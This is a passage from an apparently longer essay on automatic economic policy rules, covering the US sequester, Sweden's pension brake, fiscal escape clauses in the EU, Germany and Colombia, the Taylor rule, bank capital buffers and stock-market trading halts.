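The increase for 2018 alone was $143 billion, more than the $109 billion that the sequester was meant to save that year. The 2 percent Medicare cut lasted much longer. Congress suspended it during the pandemic, restored it in full in July 2022, and has repeatedly extended it well past its original end date of 2021.

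### Sweden's pension brake

Sweden's main public pension system also cuts pensions automatically, but only when its accounts show a shortfall. Workers' contributions finance today's pensions, and reserve funds cover temporary gaps. Each year, officials add the estimated value of future contributions to the value of the reserves, then divide the total by the value of promised pensions. If the result, called the balance ratio, is below 1, the system owes more than it can pay.

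In normal years, pensions rise with average incomes minus 1.6 percentage points, because the system pays a higher starting pension in return for slower increases later. When the brake comes on, the balance ratio also reduces the increase. If g is the growth in the income index, the first year's change in pensions is

(1 + g) × balance ratio ÷ 1.016 − 1.

The same reduction applies to the pension rights of people who are still working. When the ratio recovers, pensions and pension rights grow faster than usual until they catch up with the income index, but nobody gets back the payments lost in between.

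The reserve funds lost about a fifth of their value in 2008, and the ratio fell to 0.9672. With income growth of 0.3 percent, pensions would have dropped by 4.5 percent in 2010, an election year. In 2009 the five parties behind the pension system agreed to use the reserves' average value over three years instead of their latest value. This raised the ratio to 0.9826 and reduced the cut to 3.0 percent. The government also lowered income tax for people over 65, so the general budget absorbed part of the loss.

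Pensions fell by another 4.3 percent in 2011 and by 2.7 percent in 2014, and they didn't fully catch up until 2018. The 2010 cut reflected the accounts for the end of 2008, but by 2010 the Swedish economy was growing by about 6 percent a year. Parliament later softened the brake permanently, so each year's adjustment now uses only a third of the shortfall. This makes sudden cuts less likely, but it leaves a larger gap for later years if the shortfall lasts.

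### What makes an automatic cut last

Both cuts took effect because they would happen unless legislators acted. In Washington, neither party could pass its preferred alternative, so the sequester began even though almost nobody wanted it. Being the default was not enough to preserve it, though, because lawmakers had deliberately made the cuts bad policy so that they would work as a threat. This is close to the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, since a threat is no longer worth carrying out once it has failed to change anyone's behavior. The Swedish brake, by contrast, was meant to keep promised pensions in line with the money available to pay them.

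The size of an automatic cut also affects whether Congress lets it happen. A 1985 American law set falling deficit targets and enforced them with across-the-board cuts. By 1990 it required cuts of roughly a third in many programs, and Congress replaced it. A 2010 law requires automatic cuts if new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit, but Congress had canceled or postponed every one by the end of 2025. The Medicare cut, by contrast, is small, and it reduces payments to hospitals and doctors rather than patients' benefits. Extending it also produces savings on paper that Congress can use to offset the cost of other laws.

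How a cut's losses are distributed affects who opposes it. Sweden reduced all income-based pensions by the same percentage and protected the separate minimum pension, so no single group of pensioners could easily ask for an exemption. The US cuts that delayed flights fell on a group that could easily ask for one, air passengers, some of whom were members of Congress. It also helped that parties from both sides of Swedish politics had written the pension rules together, so none could gain much by blaming the others.

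Alonso and colleagues found that less than 40 percent of countries had any mechanism for correcting a breach of their fiscal rules. Acalin, Alonso-Albarran and colleagues argue in *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (2025) that corrections with timelines and measures set in advance could bring countries back within their limits and lower their borrowing costs. The American and Swedish cases suggest that such corrections should be small, gradual and reversible. They should probably also depend on the state of the economy, because the 2013 cuts would have harmed the recovery even if Congress had kept them in full.

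### The EU rules since 2024

In April 2024 the EU replaced its yearly structural targets with limits on spending. A country with debt above 60 percent of GDP or a deficit above 3 percent agrees on a path for its net expenditure over four years, or seven if it promises reforms and investment. The path must make it likely that debt will be falling, or at a prudent level, by the end of that period. Net expenditure leaves out interest, EU-funded spending, and the part of unemployment benefits that rises and falls with the economy. A government can exceed its path if it raises taxes to pay for the excess.

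A control account records any overspending. If a government spends 40 percent of GDP and its net expenditure grows by 3.5 percent instead of the agreed 3 percent, the account records overspending of 0.2 percent of GDP. For most countries with debt above 60 percent of GDP, the Commission considers a procedure once overspending passes 0.3 percent of GDP in one year or a total of 0.6 percent over several years.

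This helps a country in recession, since lost tax revenue no longer counts against the path. Errors in estimating potential output still affect the path when the EU sets it, but a new estimate doesn't change the target every spring. The 3 percent deficit limit remains, however, and a country that enters a procedure for breaking it normally has to improve its structural balance by at least 0.5 percent of GDP a year. The old structural balance measure therefore still applies to the governments under the most pressure.

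In 2019 no EU country was in an excessive deficit procedure. In July 2024 the EU opened procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. Romania had already been in one since 2020, and Austria followed in 2025. Italy's deficit fell from 7.2 percent of GDP in 2023 to 3.4 percent in 2024, mainly because an expensive tax credit for home renovation was winding down. France's deficit rose to 5.8 percent in 2024, and its parliament brought down two prime ministers within a year over plans to reduce it.

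## Escape clauses: suspending a rule and returning to it

Many governments that exceeded their deficit limits in 2020 had first suspended them. Some used an escape clause, a provision written in advance that lets a government suspend or loosen a rule in stated circumstances. Such a clause has to be usable in a real emergency but unattractive the rest of the time. Economists first worked out how to achieve this for central banks and exchange rates.

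### Making an override costly

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, considers a government that has promised to keep its currency fixed against another. Workers agree their wages in advance, so a surprise devaluation makes them cheaper to employ and raises employment, but it also raises prices. Breaking the promise costs the government c, for example in lost political support. If z is the percentage by which employment will fall short of the government's target under the fixed rate, the government devalues when

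gz² > c,

where g is the share of the loss that a devaluation would remove. The shortfall z is the sum of an everyday gap between the target and normal employment, this year's shock, and the devaluation that workers expected when they agreed their wages. The last part matters because workers who expect prices to rise ask for more pay, which costs jobs if the devaluation doesn't come.

Suppose, with invented figures, that g is 0.8 and c is 12.8, so the government devalues when z is above 4 percent. The everyday gap is 1 percent. One year in ten has a slump that lowers employment by another 4 percent, one year in ten has an equally large boom, and the other eight are ordinary. When the government devalues, it does best to devalue by 0.8z percent. With these figures, workers' expectations can settle at either of two levels.

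| | Workers expect little devaluation | Workers expect a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected devaluation | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Shortfall in an ordinary year | 1.4%, so the rate holds | 4.7%, so the government devalues by 3.8% |
| Shortfall in a slump | 5.4%, so the government devalues by 4.3% | 8.7%, so the government devalues by 7.0% |

In both columns, the average devaluation matches what workers expected, so they have no reason to change their expectations. The first column shows how an escape clause should work. In the second, the government uses the clause nine years in ten because workers expect it to and push up wages, which creates the shortfall. Obstfeld warns that such an outcome can be much worse than a fixed rate with no escape clause.

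The size of c, the political cost of abandoning the fixed rate, determines which outcomes are possible. If c is 18, only those in the first column are possible. If c is 24, the government keeps the fixed rate even in a slump. The useful range is narrow, and nobody can set a political cost that precisely. The cost also has to fall on the policymakers themselves, because a cost that the whole country bears doesn't correct their incentives. Obstfeld gives the example of a salary cut.

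In a 1992 model by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, a central banker is in charge of the rule, and politicians can overrule the banker only by accepting a fixed loss. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003) explains that the banker gives way in extreme cases, just enough to make overruling not worth the loss, so the politicians never do it. In the example above, a banker who would prefer never to devalue does so by about 0.9 percent in a slump, when the politicians would have liked about 4 percent. The second column also disappears, because the banker's concessions start small and grow gradually. *The Optimal Monetary Policy Rule* (Rozsypal 2013) points out that the arrangement still leaves some of the excess inflation that Kydland and Prescott described.

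A government that has bound itself to a formula can't make concessions, so it must either follow the formula or override it openly. The penalty for overriding it depends on who is watching. Lohmann argues that voters can impose the heaviest penalty but can't easily tell a justified breach from an unjustified one. Specialists can, though they have less power. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its published money supply targets and explained why to the economists and bankers who tracked them, and its reputation didn't suffer.

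Weak penalties also limit how strict a rule can be. Suppose a government will accept the worst available penalty whenever it wants a deficit more than 3 percentage points above the limit. It will then break a limit of 3 percent of GDP when it wants a deficit above 6 percent, but it will break a limit of 1 percent when it wants one above 4 percent. Marina Halac and Pierre Yared find in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest feasible penalty for any breach. If penalties are weak and extreme shocks are rare, letting governments break the limit in those shocks is better than loosening it for every year.

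That result assumes that outsiders can't see how badly a government needs the money. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, they can pay for an audit to find out. If the audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a limit plus an escape clause. The government can spend as it likes up to the limit, or it can request an audit and then spend what the audit shows to be justified.

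### What a clause has to settle

At the start of the pandemic, the IMF's *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, by Gbohoui and Medas, advised governments to define the triggering events narrowly, in numbers if possible, and to choose events outside their control. Its examples show how differently countries had written each part of their escape clauses.

| Part of the clause | Example |
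|---|---|
| Event | Ghana's law covers an epidemic or an unexpected and severe economic shock |
| Who declares it | In Brazil the government asks Congress to declare a "public calamity" |
| Scope | Panama's clause allowed 2 percent of GDP of extra deficit in 2020 |
| Time limit | Brazil's 2020 declaration ran to the end of that year |
| Path back | Switzerland has to make up extraordinary deficits with surpluses over the next six years |
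| Outside monitor | Peru's fiscal council, an independent body of experts, reviewed the government's plan to suspend its rule |

Each part involves a choice between precision and room to respond. A numerical trigger is hard to abuse but may miss an emergency nobody foresaw, as the World Bank's pandemic bonds showed. A strict path back protects the rule, though the government may have to make cuts while the economy is still weak. Panama's clause was relatively gentle, since it gave the government three years to comply again and didn't require it to make up for the extra borrowing.

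### Two crises, with and without clauses

Few fiscal rules had an escape clause in 2008, so several governments set their rules aside to spend more. Many then added clauses, including the EU and Colombia in 2011, Jamaica in 2014 and Grenada in 2015.

In 2020, nearly 80 percent of countries with fiscal rules suspended or changed them, according to *The Return to Fiscal Rules* (Caselli, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022). Close to 40 percent of those countries activated an escape clause. The rest raised their limits or suspended them with a new law or decree.

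Some governments bypassed their escape clauses. Panama's National Assembly passed a new law because the 2 percent of GDP that its clause allowed was too little, and later in the year it raised the deficit limit by 7 percentage points. Peru suspended its rule by decree for 2020 and 2021, avoiding the conditions that its escape clause would have set for returning to the rule. It then postponed its deficit target, and its deficits exceeded the revised limits in 2023 and 2024.

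Indonesia had no escape clause for its 3 percent deficit limit. It suspended the limit for three years and was back under it in 2022, a year early. High coal and palm oil prices helped, so this isn't strong evidence for improvising a suspension. It does show that a fixed end date and lucky revenue can matter more than having an escape clause already in law.

Even where an escape clause existed, the return to the rule was often its weakest part. Switzerland has one of the strictest repayment rules, but its parliament gave the government until 2035 to work off the pandemic debt, about twice the normal period. Caselli and colleagues don't think a rapid return would always have been desirable. Debt in advanced economies had risen above the limits by an average of 50 percent of GDP, and closing that gap within a few years would have required enormous cuts.

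### The EU's general clause

The EU's general escape clause, adopted in 2011, applies to a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. The European Commission proposed using it on March 20, 2020, and finance ministers agreed three days later. Governments no longer had to make the yearly budget improvements that the rules normally required. The deficit procedures remained in law, but the EU opened no new ones based on pandemic deficits, although nearly every member country's deficit exceeded 3 percent of GDP in 2020.

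The ministers set no end date. In March 2021 the Commission proposed that the decision to end the suspension depend mainly on whether output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. It expected this to happen around the end of 2021, so it kept the clause active for 2022 and planned to end it in 2023.

Output recovered by the end of 2021. But Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, energy prices soared, and in May the Commission extended the clause through 2023. At the time it was forecasting growth of 2.7 percent in 2022 and 2.3 percent in 2023. It justified the extension by the risk of a downturn, although the clause had been written for an actual one. The caution had some basis, since growth in 2023 was only about half a percent. Still, the Commission extended the clause after the EU had met the Commission's own measurable test for ending it.

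The clause stopped applying on December 31, 2023, after nearly four years. The EU's new spending rules of April 2024 kept a general clause but limited each activation to one year. Ministers can extend it by a year at a time. The rules also created a national clause for a country that faces exceptional circumstances outside its control. The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, must approve each request.

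### Germany's debt brake

Germany's constitution has contained a limit on government borrowing, known as the debt brake, since 2009. It caps the federal structural deficit at 0.35 percent of GDP. Parliament can lift the limit for a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously affects its finances. This takes a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, and a plan to repay the extra debt within a reasonable time.

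The Bundestag declared an emergency for each year from 2020 to 2022. The first repayment plan was to run for twenty years from 2023. In 2022 the Bundestag replaced the existing plans with a single schedule from 2028 to 2058, which moved the first payment to after the next election.

The Bundestag had authorized €240 billion of borrowing for 2021, but €60 billion of it turned out not to be needed for the pandemic. A new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats moved this unused borrowing authority into a climate and energy fund, so that the fund could draw on it in later years. It argued that public investment would help the economy recover from the pandemic. The coalition passed the change in early 2022 as an amendment to the 2021 budget, and 197 opposition members challenged it in the Constitutional Court.

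On November 15, 2023, the court struck the transfer down for three reasons:

1. The government hadn't shown clearly enough how the climate projects would help overcome the pandemic emergency.
2. An emergency declaration covers borrowing in the year it is made for, so the government couldn't store up permission and use it later.
3. Parliament had amended the 2021 budget after 2021 was over.

The second reason endangered much more than €60 billion, because the government had used the same method for its energy price subsidies. The government froze new spending commitments. Although the ruling had made the escape clause stricter, using it again was the quickest way to comply, and in December 2023 the Bundestag declared an emergency for the year about to end. This legalized about €45 billion of borrowing, most of which had already paid for those subsidies.

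A year later the coalition broke up over the same clause. Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted to declare another emergency to pay for support for Ukraine, and dismissed Finance Minister Christian Lindner when he refused. After the February 2025 election, the conservatives and Social Democrats changed the constitution. They recalled the outgoing Bundestag to do it, because parties likely to block the change would hold more than a third of the seats in the new one.

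Germany's March 2025 amendment exempts defense and some related security spending above 1 percent of GDP, with no upper limit. It allows a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects over twelve years, and lets the states together borrow up to 0.35 percent of GDP a year. If Germany spends 3.5 percent of GDP on defense, spending worth 2.5 percent of GDP is exempt, about seven times the ordinary federal borrowing limit.

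After the court's ruling, an emergency declaration was a poor way to pay for rearmament, which is foreseeable and takes many years. With a permanent exemption, the government at least acknowledged this openly, and the change required two thirds of both houses. But the exemption has no end date or repayment plan. Those requirements are easier to justify for a disaster than for a permanent military budget.

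### Emergencies that last for years

The EU, by contrast, treated rearmament as an exceptional circumstance. In March 2025 the Commission cited Russia's war against Ukraine and invited all member countries to apply together for the new national clause. A country with the clause can exceed its spending path from 2025 to 2028 by the increase in its defense budget since 2021, up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year. Some countries use 2024 as the starting point. A country that spent 1.5 percent of GDP on defense in 2021 and spends 2.3 percent in 2027 can exceed its path by 0.8 percent of GDP that year.

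This clause has a definite scope. When checking compliance, the European Commission compares any overspending with the actual rise in defense spending, according to its *2026 European Semester* (2026). The extra spending still counts toward the 3 percent deficit limit, so a country such as Austria may take longer to leave its deficit procedure.

When war in the Middle East drove oil above $100 a barrel in March 2026, activating the general or national clauses was "not deemed appropriate at this stage," according to a document for euro-area finance ministers reported by Proto Thema (2026). Ten weeks later the Commission offered to extend the defense clause to measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, reasoning that these also contribute to Europe's security and defense.

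Energy measures can use up to 0.3 percent of GDP a year and 0.6 percent in total from 2026 to 2028, within the existing 1.5 percent ceiling. Power grids, nuclear power and renewables qualify, but subsidies that only cushion high prices don't, according to MLex's *EU countries gain fiscal leeway for clean-energy investments through 2028* (2026). Countries that have used all their room for defense may be allowed to go slightly above the overall ceiling for energy.

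Italy became the nineteenth of the 27 member countries to use the clause. The Commission had concluded that this would not endanger the country's finances in the medium term, according to *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (Xinhua, 2026). Ministers approved it on November 9. Finance Minister Giancarlo Giorgetti called the clause an integral part of the 2027 budget, according to *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia* (Di Capua, 2026). A government that builds an escape clause into next year's budget is no longer using it to respond to a surprise. Also on November 9, Economy Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis called compliance with the rules "imperative" for their credibility, according to *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

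Defense needs will continue after the escape clause expires. Heimberger (2026), in *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, argues that the clause therefore only postpones the adjustment. A country that raises defense spending by 1 percent of GDP and keeps it there will have to raise taxes or cut other spending by that amount from 2029. Heimberger expects social programs to be especially exposed to cuts, since they make up about 40 percent of government spending in the EU. He suggests that some heavily indebted countries held back because they would have to make this adjustment later. Portugal, for instance, has made little use of the room it has.

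Colombia stretched its clause further. Its law lets the government suspend the fiscal rule for up to three years because of extraordinary events or a threat to economic stability. An independent committee must give its opinion first, but that opinion isn't binding. In June 2025 the government suspended the rule through 2027, although there was no recession or disaster and the economy was growing by about 2.5 percent a year. The government expected a deficit of 7.1 percent of GDP, mainly because revenue had fallen short and most spending was hard to cut. It argued that meeting the rule immediately would do serious harm.

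The committee advised against the suspension because it found the conditions for using the clause weren't met. S&P and Moody's both downgraded Colombia's debt before the end of the month. The president's term ended in August 2026, so returning to the rule became mainly the next government's problem. This is close to what Obstfeld warned about, since the people who decided to use the clause avoided much of the burden.

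### Broken rules and empty ones

Critics of escape clauses can point to Colombia and to the EU, which will have had some kind of clause in force for eight of the nine years from 2020 to 2028. If governments can nearly always find an emergency, investors and voters may stop expecting them to keep to the limit, and then the limit no longer restrains borrowing even in good years.

The usual argument for escape clauses is that governments break rules that have no usable exit. In 2003, EU rules excused a deficit above 3 percent of GDP only in a severe recession, and France and Germany couldn't claim one when they exceeded the limit. Halac and Yared (2014) cite both countries as examples of governments abandoning a rule by less formal means than an escape clause. Peru's decree is similar. When a government breaches a rule informally, nobody has a duty to explain how long the breach will last or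 how the government will return to the rule.

The reply is convincing for sudden shocks. In spring 2020 governments would have spent the money anyway, and escape clauses at least made many of them state a reason and some set an end date. The reply is weaker for problems that build up over years, such as Colombia's revenue shortfall or Europe's low defense budgets. A government has time to deal with these by changing taxes, spending or the rule itself, and an escape clause lets it put off that choice.

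Who judges whether there is an emergency seems to matter more than how the law defines one. The German and Colombian definitions are both fairly broad, but a German court could cancel the borrowing, and its ruling forced the government to rewrite its budget, while Colombia's committee could only publish its disagreement. In the EU, other governments make the judgment, and many of them want the same leniency for themselves.

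A fiscal council with the power to block a suspension would be stricter, but a mistaken refusal in a pandemic could do far more harm than a few years of extra debt. A safer arrangement would let a government suspend the rule at once and require outside approval only to extend the suspension, say beyond six months. The EU's general clause now works partly like this, because a suspension lapses after a year unless ministers vote to renew it. Under the rules in force in 2020, a suspension would have continued until somebody acted to end it.

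## Rules for interest rates, bank capital and trading halts

Parliaments usually have weeks or months to decide whether to suspend a fiscal rule. A central bank may have to change interest rates within days, and a stock exchange may have to stop trading within seconds. Even so, officials set interest rates and decide how much capital banks must hold, and only trading halts run fully automatically.

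### The Taylor rule

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, sets a target for the federal funds rate, at which American banks lend to one another overnight. When it raises this rate, borrowing becomes more expensive throughout the economy, which reduces spending and slows inflation. The Stanford economist John Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed this formula:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2,

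where r is the federal funds rate, p is inflation over the past year and y is the output gap, all in percent. If inflation is 2 percent and output is at its potential, the rate is 4 percent. Each extra point of inflation raises it by 1.5 points. The rate has to rise by more than inflation, because otherwise borrowing would become cheaper in real terms just as prices were speeding up. The formula closely matched what the Fed did from 1987 to 1992, except after the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Fed eased rates in response.

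Now suppose that the economy is in a deep slump, with inflation at 1 percent and output 6 percent below potential. Then

r = 1 − 3 − 0.5 + 2 = −0.5 percent.

Some economists would double the weight on the output gap from 0.5 to 1, which in this slump lowers the prescribed rate by three percentage points, to −3.5 percent. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, prefers the higher weight but concedes in Brookings' *The Taylor Rule* that research offers little basis for choosing between the two.

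No central bank can set a rate of −3.5 percent, because people would hold cash, which pays nothing, rather than lend at such a loss. Some foreign central banks have set rates slightly below zero, but the Fed has never gone below a range of 0 to 0.25 percent. Economists call the limit on how low rates can go the effective lower bound.

### Two crises at the lower bound

The Fed cut its rate by more than five percentage points in 2007 and 2008, roughly what its past behavior would have predicted, according to the San Francisco Fed's *The Fed's Monetary Policy Response to the Current Crisis* (2009). But in 2009, four of the five formulas in the Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them* gave rates below the lower bound on interest rates, and the fifth avoided this only because it has the bound built in. The Fed instead bought longer-term bonds, which pushed down long-term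 interest rates, and told the public that it planned to keep its own rate low.

In 2020 the Fed cut interest rates to their lower bound in two weeks. In the earlier crisis, this had taken from September 2007 to December 2008, as Money and Banking's *The Fed Goes to War* pointed out. The Fed also announced $700 billion of bond purchases at once. When it made its first cut, on March 3, the latest unemployment rate was below 4 percent, so a formula using published figures would have given no reason to act. The San Francisco Fed's *Mitigating COVID-19 Effects with Conventional Monetary Policy* (2020) argued that having so little room to cut made it more important to cut fast. Taylor's formula doesn't account for this, because it lowers the rate by the same amount for a given output gap whether the rate starts at 5 percent or 1 percent.

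A few months later the formulas overshot, producing deeply negative interest rates. The Fed's versions use unemployment instead of output, and each extra point of unemployment lowers the rate by one point, or by two with the doubled weight. In 2020 the resulting rates fell by about 10 and 20 points. The Fed cited these figures as part of the reason for its bond purchases. *Taylor Rules and the Inflation Surge* (Tatar and Wieland, 2024) objects that the figures exaggerated the problem, because the pandemic had also reduced what the economy could produce.

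One of the Fed's formulas accounts for the lower bound on interest rates by adding up the cuts that the bound prevented. Suppose Taylor's formula gives −0.5 percent for four quarters while the actual rate is 0.125 percent. The shortfall is 0.625 points a quarter, or 2.5 points in total. If Taylor's formula then rises to 2 percent, the adjusted formula subtracts those 2.5 points and leaves the rate at its minimum, so borrowing stays cheap for longer. The adjusted formula still doesn't determine how many bonds to buy.

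### Why the Fed keeps the decision

Taylor wrote that operating a rule like his formula requires judgment and "cannot be done by computer," and he used the oil shock of 1990 as an example. After Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46 in October. White House economists estimated that a 50 percent rise lasting a year could raise the price level by about 1 percent and later reduce output by about as much. Taken literally, the formula would have raised the interest rate by 1.5 percentage points in response to the inflation and lowered it by only half a point once output fell. But the price of oil for delivery in December 1991 had risen by only about $4, a sign that traders expected the shortage to pass. Taylor concluded that the Fed should not raise rates in response to the shock.

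The last term in the formula, the 2, is also a problem. It stands for the neutral rate, the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Nobody can observe this rate, and it changes. The median Fed policymaker put it at 2.25 percent in January 2012 and 0.75 percent in September 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Challenges Associated with Using Rules to Make Monetary Policy*. By the later estimate, a formula that still used 2 would have set the interest rate 1.25 percentage points too high. Officials could update the number, but frequent updates would remove much of the predictability that makes the rule attractive.

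The Federal Reserve compares its interest-rate decisions with several formulas. In July 2026 the formulas gave rates slightly above its target range of 3.5 to 3.75 percent, but its *Monetary Policy* (2026) called it "undesirable, at present" to follow any single rule strictly. By late October the range was a quarter point higher, and the committee that sets it voted 10–2 to leave it there (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*).

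The FORM Act, a 2015 bill that never became law, would have required the Fed to adopt a rule and let it suspend the rule only by publicly explaining its reasons to Congress. This was in effect a rule with an escape clause and a mild penalty, and its main benefit would have been to make departures from the rule visible. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that disagreement about which rule is best shouldn't stop Congress from requiring one. The Fed answers that clear goals and open explanations already give the public most of the benefits of a binding rule, including some protection against the time inconsistency that worried Kydland and Prescott.

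### Whether departures did harm

Taylor later argued for following the rule much more strictly. From 2002 to 2005 the Fed kept its rate well below the one his formula gave. Taylor (2007), in *Housing and Monetary Policy*, simulated the housing market with the higher rates and found a much smaller boom in construction, and therefore a smaller bust. If that is right, the Fed's discretion helped cause the 2008 crisis.

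Bernanke replied that the gap largely disappears with a version of the formula that doubles the weight on output, measures inflation by core consumer prices, and uses only the figures officials had at the time. He also noted that the original version implies policy was too tight in the 1990s, when share prices soared, which fits badly with the idea that easy money causes bubbles. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2010), he attributed the low rates partly to research at the time, which advised central banks to cut early when they were at risk of hitting the lower bound.

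Tatar and Wieland side with Taylor, citing the Fed's own charts, in which the Taylor rule and two variants would have raised interest rates earlier and faster. Both sides can find a formula that supports their view, which weakens the case for putting any one formula into law.

A retest of Taylor's simulation is more informative. *Off-track monetary policy and housing* (Horvath, Jawadi and Rothman, 2024) found that his equation for house prices ignored how strongly each quarter's price growth depends on earlier quarters. Once this was corrected, the model no longer reproduced the boom at all. Adding a measure of financial uncertainty produced a model that tracked both the boom and the collapse. In this new model, Taylor's higher rates would have reduced home building during the boom, but construction would still have collapsed, and house prices would have changed much less. Following the rule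 would probably have helped a little without preventing the crisis.

Taylor's supporters have a better case for 2021. The Fed's published formulas implied higher rates early that year, but the Fed waited until March 2022 to raise them and then had to add more than five percentage points in about sixteen months. It had wrongly judged that much of the inflation would pass by itself, the same kind of judgment that Taylor had approved of in 1990.

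### A capital buffer that rises with lending

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. After banks cut lending in 2008 to preserve their capital, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, designed an extra capital requirement called the countercyclical capital buffer. Authorities raise it in a credit boom, normally giving banks up to a year to comply, and can lower it immediately in a slump.

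The Basel Committee also supplied a guide for setting the buffer. The credit-to-GDP gap, g, is the ratio of private debt to GDP minus the long-run trend of that ratio, in percentage points. The suggested buffer is zero when g is below 2 and reaches its usual maximum of 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets when g is 10. (Risk weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe one.) In between, it is

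2.5 × (g − 2) ÷ 8.

Suppose a country has private debt of $1,600 billion, GDP of $1,000 billion and a trend debt-to-GDP ratio of 155 percent. The actual ratio is 160 percent, so the gap is 5 points and the suggested buffer is about 0.9 percent. Then a recession cuts GDP by 5 percent, and worried banks reduce lending by 2 percent. Debt is now $1,568 billion and GDP is $950 billion, which makes the ratio 165 percent. If the trend has barely moved, the gap is 10 points and the suggested buffer is 2.5 percent. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need about $3 billion more capital during the recession, and the quickest way to comply would be to lend less.

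The committee chose the gap because it gives reasonably good warning of crises. But the gap falls only once debt has shrunk relative to GDP, which can take years. The committee therefore told authorities to use the gap as a starting point for raising the buffer, and to rely on judgment and market signals for releasing it.

### The releases of March 2020

Authorities followed that advice when the pandemic arrived, cutting their buffers without waiting for new figures on debt or GDP. Within about a week in March 2020, Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5 percent to zero, Norway from 2.5 to 1 percent, Hong Kong from 2 to 1 percent and the United Kingdom from 1 percent to zero.

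In Britain the formula would have failed even earlier. The trend still reflected the borrowing boom before 2008, so the gap had been far below zero for years and the buffer would have been zero under the guide. The Bank of England had a buffer to release only because it had built one on its own judgment. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero, so it had nothing to lower.

It is hard to tell how much the releases increased lending, because governments were guaranteeing business loans at the same time. The Bank of England said that its cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, but this was an estimate of banks' capacity to lend rather than their actual lending. Cyril Couaillier and colleagues at the European Central Bank used records of individual loans to separate banks' behavior from firms' demand for credit, and found that banks whose capital was only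 slightly above their required buffers lent less than other banks. Supervisors had encouraged banks to use the buffers, but many kept their capital well above them because a bank that dips into its buffers faces limits on dividends and bonuses. A release helps by lowering the level of capital below which those limits apply.

Couaillier and colleagues studied the euro area's wider package of capital relief and found that banks lent more when the relief was permanent, or when it came through an established process that gave them a long time to rebuild their capital. One-off discretionary relief increased lending less, perhaps because banks couldn't tell how soon supervisors would withdraw it. Officials may therefore be better than a formula at choosing when to release capital, while banks need a rule, or at least a firm promise, about when they will have to restore it.

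### Trading halts in the United States

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, or circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current thresholds, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the loss reaches 13 percent. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. If the loss reaches 20 percent, the market closes for the rest of the day. The pauses give traders time to find cash, check the news and see whether buyers are about to return.

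The 7 percent halt came into use four times in March 2020.

| Date | When trading stopped | Loss at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | About four minutes after the opening | 7.6% |
| March 12 | About five minutes after the opening | 9.5% |
| March 16 | Within seconds of the opening | 12.0% |
| March 18 | Shortly before 1 p.m. | 5.2% |

Prices kept falling after three of the four halts, but the halts let trading resume in an orderly way, and the index never reached the 13 percent threshold. The March 16 halt came within seconds of the opening bell, too quickly for any official to have weighed the evidence and ordered it.

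### China's four days

China's circuit breaker started on January 4, 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. The index fell by 5 percent early that afternoon and reached the 7 percent limit about seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, the first halt came less than 15 minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day within about two minutes of reopening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

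The regulator blamed what economists call the magnet effect, in which prices move toward a threshold because traders rush to trade before prices reach it. Suppose a fund has to sell shares today to repay a loan, and the index is one point above the level that closes the market. Selling immediately costs the fund 1 percent, because buyers are scarce. If it waits, it expects a 50 percent chance that the market will close and it will have to sell tomorrow at a price 5 percent lower. Waiting therefore costs 2.5 percent on average, so the fund sells now. If many funds make this calculation, their sales push the index through the threshold, and expecting the closure helps to cause it, as with the devaluations in Obstfeld's model.

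China's breaker probably wasn't the only cause, because the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But on January 11, without the breaker, the index fell about 5 percent and no further.

Evidence from other markets is mixed. On October 27, 1997, the American market reopened after a first halt and fell in less than half an hour to the threshold that closed it for the day. Thresholds were then still set in points on the Dow Jones index. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz studied that day's orders on the New York Stock Exchange and found that traders had brought their trades forward. An industry group that reviewed the halts of March 2020 found no significant rush to trade before them. This is only weakly reassuring, because three of the four halts came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to anticipate them. David Abad and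 Roberto Pascual also found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where a share that hits its limit goes into a short auction. Traders there had less reason to hurry because they could still sell within minutes.

This suggests that the fear of being shut out of the market matters more than the halt itself. After the first halt, the American market has to fall another 13 percentage points before it closes for the day. In China the gap was only two percentage points, so everyone could tell from the first halt that closure was near.

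### Speed, mistakes and cliffs

A stock index is updated every second and isn't revised later, so an automatic trading halt can use information as good as any official would have. The output gap and the credit gap are estimates that arrive months late, so there is little benefit in having a formula respond to them instantly. The Fed can also call an emergency meeting within a day, and in March 2020 it cut interest rates sooner than a formula would have.

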